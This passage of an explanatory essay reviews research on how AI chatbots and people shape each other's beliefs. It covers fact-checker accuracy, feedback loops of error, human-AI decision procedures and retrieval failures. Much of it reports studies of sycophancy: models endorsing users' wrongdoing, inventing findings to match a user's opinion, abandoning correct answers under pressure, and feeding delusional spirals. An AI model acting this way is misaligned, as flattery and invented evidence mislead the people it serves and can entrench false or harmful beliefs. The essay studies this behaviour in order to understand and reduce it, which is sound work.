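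In the second of two studies, 1,072 people read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Their prior views mattered less when they read the higher figure. If two people's views on guns and politics were four points apart on a seven-point scale, their belief in the claim after the correction would differ by about 1.7 points (on a scale from −3 to 3) if they thought the fact-checker was 67% accurate, and by 1.1 points if they thought it was 97% accurate.

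Amaddio and colleagues describe this as bias, but some of it may be sensible. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely. A fact-checker that is right 67% of the time, on true and false claims alike, then says the claim is false. By the rules of probability, the first person should now think it 66% likely to be true and the second 11%. If the fact-checker is right 97% of the time, these figures fall to 11% and 1%. A rational reader's prior views should therefore matter much less with the better fact-checker. In the study they mattered only about a third less, perhaps because many participants did not believe the 97% figure. On average, they rated that fact-checker's reliability 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the 67% one.

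The study had no group that saw the claim without a correction. In earlier research by the same laboratory, attitudes to gun control had a correlation of 0.44 with belief in uncorrected claims. In this study, the correlation was 0.34 after a correction from the less accurate system and 0.23 after one from the more accurate system. So even a short correction probably reduced the influence of prior beliefs. The data are from 2023, and people may have different expectations of AI fact-checkers now.

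### One pass is not the whole loop

A model that talks people out of false beliefs has improved one pass of the loop, from model to person. Whether the loop as a whole corrects error also depends on what the next model learns from those people. Let E be people's average error, k the fraction of the distance they move towards a model's answer, and a the model's error as a multiple of theirs. After one pass, their error is

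new error = (1 − k + k × a) × E

Conversations with a model about conspiracy theories lower belief in them by about 20%, so k is about 0.2 if the theories are false and the model argues for the truth. In most of these experiments a was effectively zero because the researchers decided which side the model would take, and they would have given it the same instruction if the theory had been true. Rani and colleagues also tested their chatbot beforehand and removed the six news items it got wrong. When a is zero, people's error shrinks by 20% on each pass and roughly halves after three.

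If the next model instead learns from people and reproduces their error exactly, a is 1 and people's beliefs get no more accurate, however persuasive the model is. In the face experiment, a was about 5, because the classifier turned a bias of 3 points into 15. With k still at 0.2, people's error would then grow by 80% on the first pass. It could not keep growing at that rate, because the worst a classifier can do is call every array sad. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the people the first had biased, so we do not know how large a would have been for that classifier.

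In everyday use, no researcher tells the model which side is true, and models often go along with a user's mistake. Models may also fail to use published corrections. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online, and multiple models repeated misinformation before and after the charity wrote about the claims.

The results on sharing give some reason to hope that a can be below 1. If people's posts contained only half the error in their private beliefs, and the next model reproduced the posts faithfully, a would be 0.5 and people's error would shrink by 10% on each pass. But a could rise above 1 again if the posts were as noisy as the judgements of faces, because the next model might then exaggerate their remaining error.

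## When does a model repeat the user's mistake instead of correcting it?

A user can push a model towards one answer without meaning to. Someone who writes "I've cracked my knuckles for years, so I suppose I'll get arthritis" has told the model which answer she expects. A model that gives that answer because she expects it is showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives an example about the film *Good Will Hunting*. If a user asks whether the film has a scene that refers to Hitler, a chatbot will probably say correctly that it doesn't, but many models invent one if the user nudges them.

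Sycophancy creates a small feedback loop within a single conversation. The user's belief shapes the model's answer, which then looks like a second opinion. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts her own view twice.

### Why people's approval rewards agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people and 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The models were much more lenient than the people on that forum, though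 a Reddit vote doesn't establish who was actually in the wrong.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight turns. One version of the model endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people less sure they were right.

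In another experiment, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that supposedly came from a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that corrections also worked equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

People also preferred the model that agreed with them. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trains a model on such ratings, or who measures success by how often users return, therefore rewards agreement. Even a weak preference for agreement may make the model agree much more often. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree with a mistaken user, and 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees.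 Under Slocum and colleagues' formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, the trained model would agree 88% of the time.

### Friendlier models make more mistakes

Models can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards them for agreeing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, including some from TruthfulQA. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 is the average in the main analysis.)

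The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without suggesting an answer.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether the extra training itself caused the errors. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm training barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

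Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. People often soften unwelcome truths to spare someone's feelings, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Alternatively, raters may already have taught the models to put harmony before honesty, and training for warmth may strengthen that tendency.

### How a conversation can spiral

Some people have become convinced of bizarre things after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using one for office work and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of how this might happen. It has a user, a chatbot and a question with two possible answers, such as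 whether cracking your knuckles is harmful or harmless. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that cracking is harmful, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects some findings (two in the simulations). Each one points towards the truth with a probability of 60% and away from it with a probability of 40%.
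3. The chatbot reports one finding. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a finding. Otherwise it picks one of the real findings at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the next round begins.

Suppose cracking is in fact harmless, and the user starts out 50% sure that it is harmful. She says she thinks it is harmful, and the chatbot tells her about a study that linked it with swollen hands. She assumes the chatbot picked this finding at random. Findings like it have a probability of 60% if cracking is harmful and 40% if it is harmless, so

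P(harmful | finding) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She is now 60% sure that cracking is harmful, which makes her more likely to say so in the next round and therefore to hear another finding that supports it. A second such finding would make her 69% sure. Once she has heard 12 more findings for harm than against it, she is over 99% sure.

She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but she wrongly assumed that what she hears doesn't depend on what she said. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and willing to invent findings, its reports are no evidence about knuckles, and she should have stayed at 50%.

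Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, and which answer a user came to believe depended on the opinions she expressed early on. A chatbot that invented findings at random, whatever the user believed, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one at every level, because its inventions tended to cancel out.

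### True facts and informed users

One possible safeguard is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. In a second version of the model, the chatbot could report only real findings but could still choose which. If cracking is harmless, a finding picked at random suggests harm 40% of the time. But a sycophantic chatbot has two findings to choose from, and when the user says "harmful", it reports one that suggests harm if it can. Both findings point the other way 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears real evidence of harm the other 64% of the time.

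The table shows what the equations imply if the conversation can go on indefinitely and 60% of replies are sycophantic. The 60% figure is based on measurements of 50–70% for leading models in 2025, cited by Chandra and colleagues.

| Chatbot | Users who eventually become 99% sure of the false answer |
|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.8% |
| Sycophantic in 60% of replies, real findings only | 8% |
| Sycophantic in 60% of replies, may invent findings | 36% |

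Forbidding a chatbot to make things up prevents most of the spirals but still leaves about ten times as many as an impartial chatbot would cause. Costello and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments.

In a third version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is from how closely its findings match her opinions. If they almost always match, she stops trusting it and her belief stays near 50%. Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, because the chatbot was then reliable enough for her to believe but not sycophantic enough for her to notice. A chatbot limited to real findings did more harm to an informed user than one that could invent them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

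But the risk to this ideal user is small. The rules of probability limit her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she initially thought equally likely. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a tiny increase in risk could affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

Real users may also do much worse than an ideal one. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiralling. However, the user in the model hears only from the chatbot, while most people also have friends, doctors and other sources that could interrupt a spiral.

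### What happens in long conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. They compared statistical models of how delusions in one message affect later messages. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also had a strong, steady influence on its later ones, which tended to keep the delusion going.

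The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a real conversation may be harder to turn around than their equations imply. But Mehta and colleagues looked only at people who had shown delusional thinking, so their study can't show how often conversations spiral. It is also not an experiment, so something else in these people's lives may have affected what they wrote.

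Researchers at the University of Arizona tested whether repetition alone can make a model affirm a falsehood. They put 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", to seven models, repeating each one 50 times in the same conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood most often, in 12.3% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least often, in 0.08%. When GPT-3.5 first saw the statements it rejected 96 of them, but by the last repetition it affirmed 18. When the user argued with growing force instead of just repeating the claim, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22% of replies, though some of these may have been sarcastic.

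The university's own announcement, Kelley's *Study*, reports that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Starting a new conversation helped. When the researchers then showed the models their earlier false answers, four of the seven corrected every one, although some had made few errors to correct. All seven models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

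A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test like this if it started out right, but it would also ignore users who corrected its mistakes. Nee and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models abandoned correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they accepted the right answer when they had been wrong. GPT-4o-mini abandoned only 4% of its correct answers but accepted only 32% of corrections. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every correction but abandoned 48% of its correct answers. GPT-4o had the best balance, abandoning 8% of its correct answers and accepting 80% of corrections. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, adopted every answer the user suggested, right or wrong.

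### Corrections that readers miss

A model can disagree with a user and still answer as if the user were right. Sambara and colleagues gave models 100 patients' questions that rested on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 answers and provided what the patient had asked for, as if the assumption were true, in 73, so at least 61 answers did both. Claude Opus 4.5 did the first in 78 answers and the second in 60.

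*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements from an academic test to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. Others came from a student who wanted study resources or a professor who wanted papers, and only mentioned the statement as background. The models pushed back in 65% of their answers to the students and professors. In 29%, they mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. They challenged a claim less often if the user cited a textbook as the source rather than a friend.

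The researchers then showed some of the answers to 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese. Each person read five answers of one kind: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. They rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading, but their main task was to pick out useful search terms. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after reading explicit refutations, English speakers rated the false statements inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After indirect pushback, both figures were about 29%.

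The pattern was different among the Chinese speakers, whose beliefs changed significantly only after agreement followed by indirect pushback. This may reflect a difference in how people read indirect criticism, but it could also be chance, because the 300 participants were split across three languages and four kinds of answer, with only about 25 in each group.

These corrections were easy to overlook. The models' answers to students and professors averaged 47 lines, of which typically only two or three contained any pushback. In the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, correction was the purpose of the exchange. A patient who asks which cream prevents arthritis from knuckle cracking is more like the student. If the model recommends a cream and mentions halfway through its answer that the link with arthritis is "debated", she may remember only the recommendation.

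### Remedies and newer models

The simplest remedy is for users to ask directly whether a claim is true. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, most models challenged false statements more often when asked whether the statements were true than when given prompts that assumed they were. But asking only helps people who already have some doubt.

Developers can also prompt a model to check what it has been told. The researchers began each answer with the words "Wait a minute" and let the model write the rest. Models then challenged false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when the user asked directly. This did not always remove the praise and agreement, and it made some models challenge true statements too. The researchers did not test whether people who read the new answers held more accurate beliefs.

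Changing the tone of an agreeable answer seems to do little. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement swayed people about equally whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Ibrahim and colleagues did make one model more accurate by training it to sound cold, but the training changed how the model learned to answer as well as its tone. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though nobody knows yet whether this would keep models both warm and honest.

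Newer models seem better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

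The improvement is less clear when a user takes the falsehood for granted. In Sambara and colleagues' test, GPT-5 addressed false assumptions far more often than the older Llama-3.3-70B (88% against 50%), but it went along with them almost as often (73% against 74%). Tests like these may also miss how models behave in everyday use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the chat apps people use, and send their questions through a separate interface for programmers.

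## Does it help if people judge for themselves before seeing the model's answer?

If a user doesn't tell a model what she thinks, it can't simply agree with her. If she also writes down her own answer before reading the model's, neither answer influences the other. Her errors will then differ from the model's, and she will be right on some questions that it gets wrong. If she wrote that knuckle cracking is harmless and the model's answer is that it causes arthritis, at least one of the answers is wrong, so she has a reason to look again. If she had read the model's answer first, she might have adopted it without noticing that there was anything to check.

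*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) calculates how copying can hide errors in one example, where an AI system proposes an answer and three AI reviewers vote on it. Each of the four is right 90% of the time on its own, and their errors overlap slightly. When the proposal is wrong, all three reviewers agree with it 10% of the time if they judge before seeing it, but 60% of the time if each has an 80% chance of copying it. Copying also raises the majority's error rate from 3.5% to 9.6%, close to the 10% of a single system, even though the votes are unanimous more often.

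People who judge before seeing the model's answer can't copy it, but they may still make the same mistakes as the model. Wang shows that with only two judges, copying and a tendency to make the same errors can produce exactly the same pattern of votes.

Researchers studied the same problem in groups of people before language models existed. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing each other's estimates narrowed the range of people's answers without making the crowd more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that if a crowd is biased, its estimates gather around the biased value. But *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites work in which groups whose members learned from each other outperformed their best members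 working alone.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people to explain this conflict (*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, 2022). They found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated the influence is and how people's first estimates are distributed. For example, the five guesses about the parcel already averaged the correct 10 kg, so giving extra weight to one guesser couldn't have improved the result. After the wrong label raised the average to 13 kg, giving extra weight to the person who said 10 would have improved it.

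### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Professionals who use AI usually see its recommendation and then decide whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer.

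Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on judgements that other researchers had collected. The ten datasets contain about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the chance that offenders would be rearrested. For each case, Berger and colleagues combined the model's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without help. They compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the model's advice.

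The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the uncertainty range included zero. The overall gain was about 4.5 points. The tree needed a second person in 20–49% of cases, or seven or eight second opinions for each additional correct answer. An earlier paper by the same team, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the procedure with a majority vote among people alone. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements.

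Berger and colleagues attribute the gain over advice partly to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad. When the model disagreed with someone, that person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the model was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

A second person who doesn't know the model's answer only has to judge the case, not the advice. This person agreed with the model in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so asking a second person is worse at catching the model's errors. It still did better overall because the model was right in 77% of all cases, and in about 21 of the roughly 34 disagreements per hundred cases.

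In most tests, the tree kept its advantage even when the advice explained the model's reasoning. Four of the datasets included 16 versions of advice with explanations, and the tree was more accurate than 11 of them and less accurate than three. The second person's skill mattered more. For people of middling ability, the tree was 9.7 points better than advice when the second person was among the best performers, but 3.3 points worse when they were among the worst. A hospital could therefore use its senior doctors only to settle disagreements.

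### A worked example

Suppose people are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the first person and the model are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the person is right on 14 and the model on 24. The second person settles 70% of these disagreements correctly, which adds 26.6 right answers and brings the total to 82.6. With h as a person's accuracy and a as the model's, the formula is

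accuracy = h × a + h × [h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a]

Suppose the first person sees the model's advice and responds like the people in Berger and colleagues' data. This person keeps 80% of the 14 answers on which only they were right, and accepts the model's answer on 34% of the 24 on which only it was right. Together with the 56 shared correct answers, that makes 75.4 correct answers, which is more than the 70 they got alone but less than the 80 they would have got by always accepting the model's answer.

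The procedure can't correct the 6 questions that both got wrong, because agreement ends the process. This is a serious weakness when people and models share a misconception. Suppose 60% of people believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and the model says so too. The first person agrees with the model 60% of the time, and nobody checks the answer. In the other 40% of cases, the second person sides with the model 60% of the time. The final answer is then wrong 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one person without the model. With ordinary advice, if people who disagreed with the model accepted its wrong answer 20% of the time, the final answer would be wrong less often, at 68%.

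### Why the first answer has to count

Someone who judges first may still change a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with fictional criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, either before or after seeing the verdict of a supposed AI system. In the third case, the system's verdict contradicted the witnesses.

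Of the people who judged this case before seeing the system's verdict, 66% gave the rating that the witness statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first. But the people who judged first then had to confirm or modify the system's verdict, and only 43% of them gave the right rating at this stage, compared with 34% of the other group. That difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong verdict outright. Most of the rest chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the witness statements and the system's verdict.

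A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the system's verdict. Yet after both groups had responded to the system, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right on all three cases where the system was wrong.

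Judging first therefore protected people's initial judgements but not their final verdicts. Asking users to think before they consult a model may achieve little if they can then replace their answer. The confirmation tree avoids this problem because the first answer counts as a vote that the person can't revise. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else examines any disagreement.

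Training the model on people's first answers instead of their final ones would also reduce double counting. The model's answer to a question would not affect people's first answers to it, but what they had learned from the model before still could.

### Advice from several models

People can also consult several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 participants in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple decision programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

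On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the typical participant scored 64% with one and 68% with three. Three advisers did not reliably improve accuracy on the reoffending task, and five were not reliably better than one on any task.

Participants often followed unanimous advice even when it was wrong. If all three advisers disagreed with a participant's correct answer, participants kept it only 21–42% of the time, depending on the task. If one adviser agreed with them, they kept it 60–75% of the time. But dissent also made people less likely to accept the majority's answer when it was right.

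When one of the five advisers dissented, the share of people who switched to the majority's answer fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. When the advisers split three to two, their advice did not reliably make people more accurate, and on two of the tasks it left them less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing people minority views as well as the consensus. This can help only if at least one adviser doesn't share the others' mistake, and language models often make the same mistakes.

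### Does early help spoil later judgement?

People who often use a model may repeat its errors in cases they judge alone. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, looked for this effect at a teaching hospital in China. In one experiment, 240 medical trainees attended a lecture and a workshop on lung scans, then judged whether 30 new scans showed cancer. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or, for benign cases, from three years of follow-up. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

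One group never had AI help. A second saw the system's assessments beside the first 15 scans. A third saw the system's estimates only during the workshop. The table shows how the groups did on the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without help.

| AI help | One trainee | Majority vote of three | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| On the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
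| In the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

The last column applies the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. If three trainees are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and err independently, then at least two of them are right with probability

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁(1 − p₂)p₃ + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃

He and colleagues averaged this over possible trios and compared it with how the trios' votes would have turned out. The votes fell short of that average by 5.2 points without AI help, by 2.6 after help on the first 15 scans, and by 5.8 after help in the workshop. Both kinds of help made trainees more accurate, but only help on real cases also made their errors less dependent on one another.

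The smaller shortfall in the second group could be due only to its higher accuracy, which leaves fewer errors to share. But He and colleagues also counted how often trainees erred on the same scans. Their counts imply a correlation between two trainees' errors of about 0.12 in that group, compared with 0.23 without AI help and 0.24 after help in the workshop. Three trainees from the second group were therefore equivalent to about 2.4 independent judges instead of 2.0, by the formula for the effective number. Some of the remaining correlation is probably there because some scans are harder than others.

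These trainees did not judge the first 15 scans before seeing the AI's assessment, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is necessary. He and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned because they could compare the assessment with the scan. The trainees were also good at telling when the AI was wrong. They departed from its answer 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. By contrast, in Rani and colleagues' small study, people's unaided accuracy on news items fell over a month of using a chatbot. He and colleagues tested only beginners, over a short period, with cash prizes for the best performers, so long-term use could have different effects.

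In an earlier experiment with 336 trainees, higher accuracy also masked a greater risk of missing cancers. Trainees who had AI help only in the workshop were right on 71.0% of scans when working alone, compared with 67.8% for those without help. But trios of the trainees who had AI help would have missed 23% of the cancers, compared with 17.5% for trios without help, because they had become more reluctant to call a scan malignant.

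### When a separate judgement is worth the cost

If a model is much more accurate than the people who check it, their judgements can make the result worse. In Berger and colleagues' hotel data, where the task was to spot fake reviews, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, barely better than chance. The confirmation tree beat ordinary advice by 6.6 points, but following the model would have been far more accurate than either. In one version of the task, people were also told how accurate the model was, and they did 6 points better than the tree.

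The confirmation tree overrules a model only when two people independently disagree with it. If errors are independent, it is therefore more accurate than the model alone when

[h / (1 − h)]² > a / (1 − a)

People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 7 to 3 of being right, and squaring those odds gives about 5.4 to 1. The tree then helps if the model is right less than about 84% of the time. The table shows results for four combinations, assuming people respond to advice as they did in Berger and colleagues' data.

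| One person | Model | Person with advice | Confirmation tree | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 83% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% | 93% | 26% |
| 70% | 90% | 78% | 87% | 34% |
| 51% | 87% | 64% | 69% | 49% |

In the first row, replacing advice with the tree requires about five second opinions for each additional correct answer. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but not for sorting beer reviews. If an organization could let the model decide alone, using the tree would require 138 human judgements per 100 cases to gain only 2.6 correct answers, or about 53 judgements for each one. The gain is smaller, and can become a loss, when people and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

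Using more models instead of people is cheaper, but how well it works depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Wang compared arrangements on a fixed budget, with people who were right 80% of the time and AI systems that were right 90% of the time at a quarter of the cost. If the AI systems' errors were independent, the best arrangement was an AI proposal with six AI reviewers and no people. If the systems all made the same errors, the best arrangement was a person's proposal, one AI reviewer that didn't see the proposal, and a second person to settle any disagreement. People were worth including in that case, despite making twice as many errors, because their errors were different from the AI systems'.

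## Does looking up sources keep a model's answers tied to the facts?

Retrieval can turn up evidence, such as the X-ray study of knuckle cracking, that is better than another person's or model's opinion, but it can also turn up a parenting blog that repeats the myth.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A typical system works in five steps:

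1. It turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "knuckle cracking arthritis study".
2. It searches an index of pages. An older method called BM25 scores pages by the words they share with the query, and rare words count for more. Newer methods compare meanings, so they can also find a page about "popping finger joints".
3. It ranks the results and keeps a few, often five or ten. Some systems use a language model for the ranking.
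4. It gives the model the text of these results along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer from this text and from what it learned in training, and usually cites some of the pages.

More advanced systems let the model read the first results and then search again.

Many errors arise before the model reads a source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reporting, in six languages. The best three were right 94–96% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 39% came from failing to find a relevant page and 33% from using a page on the same subject that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

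The chatbots averaged 79% accuracy in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages, because they often answered Hindi questions from English pages. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The researchers scored answers against the BBC's articles, so their test doesn't show which figure is right.

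Reading sources correctly is harder when the answer is a judgement instead of a single detail. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims with the evidence needed to judge them, mixed with irrelevant passages. A small model judged 186 claims correctly. A larger model from the same family judged only 156 correctly, because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. When they withheld the relevant evidence, the systems they tested still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims.

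Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems. Huo cites research which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

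### Correcting one error and importing another

Looking up sources often helps a model with facts it never learned or learned badly. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested five older models and found that answers based on retrieved documents were usually more accurate than answers from memory.

Searching can also help a model answer correctly when a user's question contains a false assumption. The Stanford researchers changed one detail in some of their questions to make the premise false. Grok 4 detected 59% of these changes but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because its searches often turned up the true facts. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% but answered 55% correctly.

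But a model that searches the web can also find falsehoods there. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false news stories in August 2024 and again a year later, when they had gained web search. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. The remaining replies, which debunked the story, therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Among answered questions, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%.

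Search may not explain all of that increase. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had also changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions, and the questions the chatbots used to decline may have been harder.

More recent results look better, though they come from a different test. Huo reports that in NPR and NewsGuard's test on foreign propaganda, six chatbots with web access debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Google's AI search summaries usually debunked the stories, but Bing's usually did not. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

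The supply of reliable pages seems to affect accuracy. Huo cites a working paper that found AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. This doesn't prove that the sites caused the failures, since some stories may have had little reliable coverage.

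Shortages of this kind are common in breaking news, when false claims reach the web before anyone has checked them. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, X users asked the platform's built-in chatbot, Grok, whether reports were true. eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) says that its replies often contained more misinformation, and that platforms were cutting back on human fact-checkers at the time.

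### Ten articles that rest on one report

In June 2025, a false claim spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux replied that its tracking data showed no flight had entered Iranian airspace. But *The Telegraph* and other established outlets had repeated the claim. It filled search results, and chatbots presented it as fact, according to NewsGuard.

Suppose ten articles make a claim like this. If each comes from a reporter who investigated independently, they are strong evidence. If nine copied the tenth, they are worth no more than one. For a reader who starts out undecided, the odds that the claim is true should be

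odds = [p / (1 − p)]^m

Here p is the probability that a report is right, and m is the number of independent reports, regardless of how many pages repeat them. If p is 70%, ten independent reports justify odds of about 4,800 to 1, while ten articles that all repeat one report justify only 7 to 3.

This difference matters most when better evidence appears. Suppose a flight log that is right 95% of the time contradicts the claim. This divides the odds that the claim is true by 19. A reader who knows that all ten articles rest on one report should then think the claim 11% likely to be true, while a reader who mistakes them for ten separate reports will still think it 99.6% likely. If a system passes only the top ten results to the model, the ten copies may leave no room for the flight log.

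### When generated pages fill the search results

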